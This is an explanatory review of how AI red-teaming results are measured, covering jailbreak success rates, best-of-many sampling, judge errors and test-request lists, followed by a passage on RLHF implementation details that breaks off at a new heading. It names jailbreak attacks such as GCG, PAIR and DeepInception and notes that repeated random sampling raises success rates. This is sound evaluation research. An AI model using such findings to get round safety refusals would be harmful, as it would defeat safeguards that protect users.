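By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Computer security professionals later adopted the term for exercises in which staff think like an attacker. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

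Feffer and colleagues compared six public red-teaming exercises, which covered GPT-4, Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and the models at DEF CON. Some developers recruited specialists in fields such as national security or law, others hired crowdworkers, and DeepMind had language models attack a language model. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two developers reported six to seven months of testing before release. The time limits affected what people found, and some crowdworkers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and none led a developer to withhold a model.

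The same survey sorted 104 research papers by approach. In 20, people did the probing by hand. In another 42, they also used AI to write test cases or spot errors, and the remaining 42 relied on automated search or attacked a specific part of a system. The survey found no definition of red-teaming common to these papers.

The term "red-teaming" still has a broad meaning. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes red-teaming at Microsoft as imitating real attacks on whole products, which goes beyond what benchmarks for a single model can test. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks aimed at technical risks, while a risk manager compared the job to content moderation done in advance. Other researchers run a fixed list of requests through an automated attack, have a second model score the responses,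 and report the attack success rate as a percentage.

Two red-teaming exercises with the same purpose can give their testers very different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. One exercise asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while some automated methods use prompts of more than 500 words.

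They then tested whether instructions alone can change the success rate. They rewrote five published sets of instructions into 45 versions, gave each version to the same attacking model, and collected 20,812 usable responses from five target models. Instructions with examples of harmful behaviour had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm had a rate of 15.1%, compared with 18.7% for those that didn't. These two comparisons don't isolate the effect of examples or definitions, because both came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. The researchers did control how narrowly the instructions named the risk. Across all targets, the rate stayed between 16.1% and 18.3%, but for one small Mistral model and one type of harm it fell from 23.8% with the broadest wording to 9.7% with the narrowest.

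### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine when two attack success rates can be compared. They concentrate on jailbreaks, attacks that try to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Suppose a team finds that one jailbreak succeeds on 65% of requests and another on 40%. The first succeeded more often in this experiment, but calling it the better jailbreak is also a claim about requests and responses that the team never tested. A team that makes this claim is using the two percentages as estimates and has to say what they estimate.

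In their framework, the estimand depends on four things, and something in the experiment stands in for each:

| | What it settles | What stands in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | which responses count as undesirable | a judge |
| Distribution of goals | which harmful requests matter, and how often each one occurs | a list of test requests |
| Conditions | what the attacker knows, has access to and can spend | the settings of the attack and the target |
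| Aggregation | how the outcomes of several tries become one verdict per request | a counting rule |

The simplest estimand is the probability that a single response to a randomly drawn request meets the success criterion. Let $P$ be a request drawn from the distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$, $L(P)$ the system's response, and $s$ a function that equals 1 if the response is undesirable and 0 otherwise. Then

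$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(P);P) = 1\,\big]$$

To compute the rate it reports, a team uses its own judge in place of $s$ and its own list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$. Despite its name, the attack success rate is a share of requests, so if a team makes 100 attempts at each of 50 requests, the denominator is usually 50, not 5,000.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires the two estimands to be comparable. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement, even with many patients. Measurement validity requires each rate to measure its estimand accurately. Adding test requests reduces random error but doesn't correct a biased judge or an unsuitable list of requests.

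### One response or the best of 392

Their main example of incomparable estimands comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an earlier attack, GCG. For GCG, Huang and colleagues generated one response per request. For Generation Exploitation, they generated 392 responses per request, picked the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, and counted the request as a success if the judge agreed that it was harmful.

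If each response to a request has an independent probability $p$ of being harmful, the probability that at least one of $K$ responses is harmful is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is 98%. So a request that fails 99% of the time on a single try almost always counts as a success under the more generous rule. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 could reflect a better attack, the extra tries or both, and we can't tell which from the published figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the many versions of each request that it already produces.

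They also reran part of the original study to find out what had raised the success rate. Huang and colleagues had varied the settings that control how random the model's output is and concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. In the new runs on the same 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as the output became more random.

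This is possible because different distributions can have the same average. If two of ten requests always succeed and the other eight never do, the success rate is 20% with either one try or 50. If instead each request succeeds on a fifth of tries, the rate is still 20% with one try, but with 50 tries nearly every request succeeds at least once. The more random settings moved the model from something like the first case towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but fewer had no chance at all.

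Published attacks can look strong when the baseline is weak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, counting a request as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but their baseline was a single response to each unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries as well. On Llama 2 7B Chat, with highly random output, the unaltered requests reached a success rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 0.88, with a margin of 0.04, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. But the new baseline is high enough that anyone reporting a best-of-50 result should show that the attack beats repeating the unaltered request.

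Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. With one response per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, one judge counted all 50 requests as successes and another counted 25. They also compared two attacks on Vicuna, rewriting and DeepInception, under different response limits. Rewriting's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could use up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one, but 50 points lower when both could use five. The change also restricted how rewriting searched for a successful prompt, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

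Attacks also have settings of their own. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two attacks on the same 100 requests under many settings and reported three summaries of the results. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

| Attack | Settings tried | Average setting | Best single setting | Requests that succeeded under any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
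| PAIR | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Bijection learning | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |

The average measures how the attack typically performs. The best single setting is relevant to an attacker who can try only one setting, and the last column is relevant to a defender facing an attacker with time to try them all. PAIR has the higher average, but bijection learning scores higher on the other two measures. The average also depends on which settings the team includes, so adding a few poor ones would lower it without any change in the attack.

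Papers don't name these quantities consistently. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. The paper that introduced the attack GPTFuzzer uses "Top-1" for the success rate of the single best prompt template. PAIR's Top-1 rate would be 88% under the first definition and 69% under the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and that the published code often leaves out the calculation, so a reader may be unable to tell which definition a paper used.

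### Judges that make uneven mistakes

Two teams with the same estimand can still get misleading results if their judge is wrong. Let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly identifies, and FPR the false positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as harmful. With one response per request, the expected attack success rate is

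$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally unsafe and a judge that is equally accurate on both:

| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

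For system B, the judge catches 90% of the harmful half and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless half, which gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. For system A, it has fewer false positives but misses more harm. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that system A is safer, and the judge's 80% accuracy on both systems would seem to support that conclusion.

If the team knows both error rates for each system, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

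$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5. To find the error rates, the team has to check a sample of each system's responses by hand against a clear success criterion. Few jailbreak studies report their judge's performance separately for each target.

There is some evidence that judges' errors differ between models. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, their attack had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT, which reversed the order. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the problem would remain with newer ones, because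 each new model has its own style of refusal that a judge can misread.

Judges can also err more on some attacks than on others. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three models with three judges. The first judge counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third is the model Qwen3-30B, prompted to score each response with instructions from StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark, that reward specific and convincing answers. The table shows the results for three of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

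| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

When attacks are scored by whether responses contain refusal phrases, "low-resource languages" is the best of the eight and PAP the second worst. When Qwen3 is the scorer, PAP comes first and low-resource languages last. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the 50 responses that the classifier's scorer had selected for low-resource languages on Vicuna, and found that in 31 of them the model had only translated the request into English, which avoids a refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm.

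Qwen3 is not always stricter than the other judges. In the DeepInception row, it found 56 successes out of 150 where the classifier found none. Nobody has checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels for these responses, so its judgments may not be correct. The judges may also be applying different criteria. A response can avoid a refusal without giving useful harmful information, and a researcher could reasonably want to count either.

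A judge's errors can inflate the attack success rate more when each request gets more tries. Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random. With one response per request, the attack scores 1%. If the team counts a request as a success when the judge flags any of 392 responses, the same attack scores 98%. The judge would look excellent if tested on single responses, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including how responses are selected.

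### Harmful requests that break no policy

The list of requests can distort an attack success rate as much as the judge can. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. Without a jailbreak, the models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and in some categories the rate was above 80%. These rates could mean that the models were very unsafe or that many of the requests were harmless.

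Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that were harmless. The "adult content" category includes questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the requests ask whether the model can do something, such as write a high volume of campaign posts, without supplying the details it would need, so a model can answer by asking for more information without writing any campaign material.

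Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 0.80 for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. That conclusion does not follow if most of the requests are borderline or acceptable. The reclassification also depends on judgement, and other readers might classify some of the borderline cases differently. They would first have to define a violation in more detail than the original study did.

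Lists of test requests also make it hard to compare kinds of harm. If the requests about hate speech are subtle and those about crime are crude, a model may do worse on hate speech only because that test was harder. The comparison would make sense if each list were a sample of what users ask, because it would then show how often the model misbehaves in practice, but most lists contain whatever requests their creators thought of.

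### What a clean result can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence of safety a developer has when its system refuses every request on a list. If a system fails on a share $p$ of requests, the probability that $n$ independent requests reveal no failure is $(1-p)^n$. AdvBench, a widely used list, has 520 requests.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 requests reveal no failure | Requests needed to bring that chance below 5% |
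|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A result with no failures on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. The developer can always report an upper limit. After 520 requests without a failure, the failure rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. For a harm such as help with a mass-casualty weapon, that limit may be far too high to be reassuring.

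Kaur also asks how far a result should shift someone's belief between two hypotheses, that the failure rate is $p$ and that it is half of $p$. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

With 520 requests and $p$ = 1 in 1,000, this factor is 0.77. Someone who began at 50% would move to about 44% after a clean result and to about 61% after a single failure. With $p$ = 1 in 100, a clean result would move them from 50% to about 7%. Kaur concludes that for common failures a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because at 1 in 100 both results favour the lower rate. The expected number of failures is about five under the higher rate and two or three under the lower, so even one failure is fewer than expected under either.

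These calculations assume that every request is an independent trial. Many lists contain families of similar requests based on one template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the rest. If each family has 25 members and responses within a family have a correlation of 0.1, a list of 520 requests provides only as much information as about 153 independent ones. Prompts are also not independent when a human expert tries a hundred of them, adapting each to the last response. In Kaur's terms, the hundred prompts are one trial, and a second trial would mean starting again with a different person.

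The unit of counting also matters when failures do occur. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 requests, which puts the failure rate per request between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. The company generated five responses to each request, or 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

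Automated or expert attacks might find rare failures with fewer tries than a fixed list. Kaur shows that the value of these attacks as evidence depends on how often they succeed against safe systems as well as unsafe ones. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the attack instead works on 85% of safe systems, a failed attempt lowers the odds only by a factor of 1.5. The reported success rate could be the same in both cases. To estimate both rates, a team would have to test the attack on systems already known to be safe or unsafe, and few laboratories publish such results.

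Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and assumes the failure rates because reliable measurements for current models are scarce. The calculations also apply only to requests like those on the list. In a comparison with 9,089 real user queries, the requests in two popular benchmarks resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This difference is unsurprising because the queries were ordinary ones, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

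### When an example is enough

Many red-teamers are not trying to measure a success rate. Someone who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's address has shown that the system can do this, and the developer can start fixing it without knowing how many other attempts failed. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude such work from their argument, which applies only when people compare success rates. The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues suggests that this kind of search is useful in practice. In all six exercises, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

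Using different procedures may even help when the goal is to find examples. In the PAIR experiment, the best setting succeeded on 69 of the 100 requests, and the other settings together succeeded on 19 more. Two red teams with different skills and instructions would probably also find more examples between them than two teams with the same skills and instructions.

However, an example still requires a success criterion, because somebody has to decide that the output is harmful. Examples also can't show how much remains undiscovered. Feffer and colleagues note in their later study of instructions that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that its instructions didn't cover. A developer who reports that a red team found 12 faults is giving examples, but if the developer adds that the previous model had 30, the two counts are being compared as measurements, and readers need to know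 whether both teams had the same time, instructions and definition of a fault.

### What shared benchmarks leave open

HarmBench and JailbreakBench each provide a standard list of requests and a standard judge to help make results comparable. JailbreakBench also distinguishes between attackers with different levels of access to the model. When two teams use the same benchmark, many of the discrepancies described above disappear.

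Teams that use the same benchmark can still differ in how they run an attack. Maple and colleagues point out that HarmBench standardises the requests and the judge, but not the variant of an attack to be tested. They used HarmBench's requests and judge throughout, but the success rate of bijection learning on Mistral-7B still ranged from 0% to 81%. A team that tunes its own attack and runs a rival with default settings can use the benchmark correctly and still produce an unfair comparison.

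Standard materials can also make an error uniform without removing it. HarmBench found that success rates fell as models wrote longer responses, and recommended that everyone use a fixed length. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge was at fault, since extra text at the end of a harmful response would not normally make it harmless. A fixed length stops this error from varying with length, but the judge may still misjudge one model's responses more often than another's. They therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates for each target system and, where relevant, each attack. A shared list of requests can also become less useful over time. If a developer trains a new model on the requests, the benchmark no longer gives a fair comparison with the old model, which was not trained on them.

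Tests can also be comparable without identical procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing a system for toxic speech in Canada, where people use it in English and French. The two tests need a common definition of toxic speech, but different requests and probably different judges. Using the English test for both groups of users would make the results less comparable, even though the procedure would be more uniform.

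## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model to write answers that people prefer. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict these judgements, and then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the technique became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text.

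RLHF is a series of training runs, each with its own data and settings, and a choice in an early run affects every later one. Researchers use patching and steering, by contrast, on models whose training is finished.

### The three stages

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, followed the classic pipeline to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to continue each post with a human-written summary.

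For the next stage, people read two summaries of the same post and mark the better one. The researchers add a layer to the SFT model that returns a single number, and train the result as a reward model $r_\phi$. If $x$ is the post, $y_c$ the chosen summary and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

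The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that people prefer the first summary, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. The loss depends only on these gaps, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it. The zero point of the reward scale is therefore arbitrary.

In the last stage, a copy of the SFT model, now called the policy $\pi_\theta$, writes summaries for the reward model to score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to maximise

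$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{SFT}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the policy could drift toward producing odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each token $t$ it needs an advantage $A_t$, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected, and the ratio $\rho_t$ between the token's probability under the updated policy and under the policy that wrote it. A separate value network supplies the expectation. PPO maximises the average of

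$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops pushing the policy once its probability has risen by 20%.

The label "RLHF" leaves choices open at every stage:

| Stage | Choices |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | whose examples to use, how to shorten long prompts, which token marks the end of an answer |
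| Reward model | who compares the answers, which answers they see, where in the text to read off the score, where to put zero |
| Policy optimisation | which algorithm, how large $\beta$ is and whether it changes, how to estimate the KL divergence and where to apply it, how the value network starts, how to scale rewards and advantages, how to average over tokens, what to do with unfinished answers |

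### Lessons from simulated robots

PPO is older than its use in language models. Researchers first tested it on simulated bodies that learn to walk, and found there that the code could matter as much as the algorithm. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, took trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the forerunner of PPO, from three public codebases: one by Schulman and colleagues (2015), one by Duan and colleagues (2016) and OpenAI's Baselines library. They used the same network size throughout and averaged five runs. These are the final rewards on two tasks:

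| Source of the TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| Duan and colleagues | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

The implementation that scored lowest on HalfCheetah scored highest on Hopper, although its lead there is within the margin of error. Scores also vary by chance. When Henderson and colleagues ran one specification ten times on HalfCheetah and split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' scores differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

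Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked why PPO beat TRPO. Most people credited the clipping. The standard PPO code, however, also contained nine changes that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as dividing rewards by a running standard deviation and lowering the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without these details, using at least 80 agents for each figure:

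| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Standard PPO outscores plain TRPO by 501, 470 and 220 points on the three tasks. When both algorithms use the implementation details, PPO's lead shrinks to 242 and 47 points on the first two tasks, and TRPO wins by 224 on the third, Humanoid. The Humanoid result may overstate TRPO's advantage, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but kept the standard ones for PPO. They also tested PPO without clipping, using the best details they found for that version. It scored higher on all three tasks than PPO with clipping but without the details.

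### Reproducing one published result

Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work (Stiennon et al.). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each. They used one learning rate for all three training stages, whereas OpenAI had searched for separate ones. As in the original, larger models did better. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from their best 6.9B model beat the human reference summaries nearly 80% of the time.

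Huang and colleagues' paper lists 25 implementation details, some of which they had to reconstruct. OpenAI's original paper gives the spread of the reward layer's starting weights as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the length of the model's activations, but the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. When $d$ is 2,048, the two differ by a factor of about 45. Huang and colleagues also had to guess that OpenAI reused its prompts, since it trained on a million episodes and the dataset has only 116,722 posts.

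Many of the details concern text handling. If a post is too long, for example, the code drops its last paragraph so that the text doesn't break off mid-sentence. Padding tokens fill short texts up to a common length, and developers commonly use the end-of-text token for this. Training code ignores padding, so it then also ignores the token that marks the end of each summary, and the model may never learn to stop.

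The effect of one implementation detail can depend on another. The reward model learned to score summaries only at the end token, so a summary without one has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give such summaries a reward of −1, as they suspect OpenAI did. How harsh this penalty is depends on the reward scale's zero point, which is arbitrary; they set it so that the reference summaries average 0. In one of their examples, the 6.9B reward model gave a finished summary from the 1B SFT model −3.4, which is 2.4 points less than an unfinished one would have received. Their final models still learned to end their summaries.

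Huang and colleagues measured the effects of only a few details. Padding the text on the left instead of the right changed the average reward of the 6.9B model by about 0.0005, which is negligible. The source of the human comparisons mattered much more. The 1B reward model matched the human choice on 51% of the pairs in one batch of annotations and 77% in another. The paper is therefore good evidence that this combination of 25 choices works, but it doesn't show which of them another team could safely change.

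### How current implementations differ

Lambert notes that popular open-source tools for RLHF still vary widely, including in how they initialize the value network. In InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, and Tülu 3, an open model, the value network started from the reward model. Other teams start it from the SFT model with a random output layer, or occasionally from a fresh language model. Lambert says this choice can have a large effect on performance.

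Implementations also differ in how they set the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$. Early ones adjusted it during training to keep the policy at a target distance from the SFT model, whereas most current ones fix it. Two runs with an adaptive penalty may end at a similar distance after using different values of $\beta$, while runs with the same fixed $\beta$ can end at different distances. A published value of $\beta$ is therefore of little use unless the paper also states whether it was fixed or adaptive.

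A method called "PPO" can run without clipping, PPO's main feature, ever taking effect. Many teams take only one gradient step on each batch of answers, so the policy is still identical to the one that generated the answers. Every ratio $\rho_t$ then equals 1, and clipping never applies. Lambert points out that PPO reduces to a plain policy gradient in this case. Tülu 3 used four passes over each batch for its 8B and 70B models but only one for its 405B model, so clipping could affect only the smaller models.

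Implementations can also differ outside the algorithm, where the difference is easy to miss. Many systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the model. Lambert explains that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical model weights, because they use different numerical precision and split up the computation differently. Several frameworks now correct for this by reweighting tokens, with an upper limit on the token weights.

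### One penalty, two places

Lambert reports that some developers subtract the KL penalty from the reward, as is traditional with PPO, while others add it to the loss. The second method comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the value network with a comparison between several answers to the same prompt.

They also have to estimate the divergence, because computing it exactly is too costly. Suppose the policy gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and the SFT model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true divergence is 0.144. The simplest estimator takes the logarithm of the ratio for whichever token the policy produced, which is 0.693 for one token and −0.405 for the other. An alternative called $k_3$ gives 0.193 and 0.095:

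$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{SFT}}, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{SFT}}{\pi_\theta} - 1 - \log\frac{\pi_{SFT}}{\pi_\theta}$$

Both average to 0.144, and $k_3$ varies less. As measurements of distance, they are interchangeable apart from the noise.

They stop being interchangeable once they are part of the loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, prints code for a "GRPO-style" loss that contains $\beta k_1$. Training follows the gradient of the loss, and for tokens drawn from the policy itself, the average gradient of $k_1$ is

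$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(v) = \nabla\sum_v \pi_\theta(v) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

On the first update after sampling, a $k_1$ penalty in the loss adds noise but hardly pulls the policy back toward the SFT model. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward does pull it back, because the algorithm then uses the value of $k_1$ and not its gradient. Putting $k_3$ in the loss also works, but its gradient is on average that of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the SFT model to the policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives separate losses for the two directions. The same reported setting, "a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$", may therefore constrain the policy differently in two papers, and in one of them barely at all.

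### Long answers and short ones

The algorithm produces a loss for every token, and developers have to combine these losses into one number. Standard GRPO averages within each answer and then across answers, which gives every answer equal weight. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, averages over all tokens at once, which gives every token equal weight. Dr. GRPO, another variant, divides each answer's total by a fixed maximum length.

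Take a batch with one answer of 10 tokens and one of 100:

| Rule | Weight of each token in the short answer | Weight of each token in the long answer | Total weight of the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per answer | 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.05 | 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.005 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Average over all tokens | 1/110 ≈ 0.009 | 1/110 ≈ 0.009 | 0.09 and 0.91 |
| Fixed length of 100 | 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.005 | 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.005 | 0.05 and 0.5 |

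If two answers are wrong and one is ten times as long as the other, averaging the loss over each answer's tokens penalises each token of the long one a tenth as much as each token of the short one. When answers are right, the same averaging reinforces each token of a short answer more strongly than each token of a long one.

The algorithm's name doesn't show which averaging rule a team used. Lambert's code for GRPO averages per answer, whereas the "GRPO-style" code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* averages over all tokens. Splitting a batch into parts to fit memory limits and adding up the gradients can also change the rule, even if nobody edits the formula. Lambert warns that this may shift the balance between short and long answers. In the example, if each part holds one answer and the code averages over the tokens in that part, the weights return to a ratio of ten to one.

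Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, ran a controlled comparison of such choices. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in the same software framework. For each size, they used both the base model, which has only been pretrained, and the aligned model, which has also been post-trained. Each batch contained 128 problems with eight answers each. They trained on easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 problems each and tested on six mathematics benchmarks.

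In these experiments, the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, so they use no reward model or human preferences. Lambert calls this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and describes it as otherwise very similar to RLHF. The rankings may not carry over to RLHF, because a learned reward varies continuously and contains errors that a policy can exploit.

For the 8B base model, averaging over all tokens led to faster learning and higher accuracy, especially on hard problems. For the aligned 8B model, averaging per answer worked better on most datasets. Liu and colleagues also varied the upper clipping limit between 0.2 and 0.32. Raising it helped the aligned models but did little for the base models or harmed them. The aligned 4B model did best at 0.32 and the aligned 8B model at 0.28.

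Most of these results appear only as learning curves. The shaded bands show how much a smoothed curve oscillates, not the variation between repeated runs, which Henderson and colleagues found to be large. Training also raised the aligned models' accuracy by only about 2%, which left little room for one rule to outperform another.

### Scaling the advantages

Papers recommend conflicting ways to turn rewards into advantages. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the answers to the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Dr. GRPO drops the division, and REINFORCE++ computes the average and standard deviation over the whole batch.

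Suppose a batch has two prompts with eight answers each, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. On the hard prompt one answer is right, and on the medium prompt four are. A right answer then has these advantages:

| Average taken over | Divided by | Hard prompt | Medium prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| the prompt's answers | nothing | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| the prompt's answers | standard deviation for the prompt | 2.65 | 1.00 |
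| the prompt's answers | standard deviation for the batch | 1.89 | 1.08 |
| the batch | standard deviation for the batch | 1.48 | 1.48 |

Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. It also weakens any KL penalty in the loss relative to the reward, because the division applies only to the reward. On the hard prompt, where the standard deviation is 0.33, the reward counts three times as much relative to the KL penalty as it would without the division, for the same $\beta$.

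Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation made training unstable on easy problems. The models soon got almost everything right, so the standard deviation shrank towards zero and the advantages grew very large. On hard problems the division made little difference. They got the best results by combining the prompt's average with the batch's standard deviation. With this combination and averaging over all tokens, a simple PPO loss outperformed both GRPO and DAPO. Their description of the stability test is ambiguous, because the text refers to an average over the batch but the formula gives an average over one prompt's answers.

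The right group for normalising can also depend on the application. *Dr. MAS* (2026) trains several language-model agents that work together. Using one average and one standard deviation for all agents made training slow and unstable. Computing either of them separately for each agent made training smoother and improvement faster.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models only on their wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, or only on their right ones, each with +1. The software library, verl, normalises advantages by default, which includes subtracting the average. When all rewards are the same, this leaves zero and would have prevented any learning, so the researchers had to switch normalisation off. A team that overlooked the default could have reported that negative reinforcement has no effect.

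### Training without the penalty

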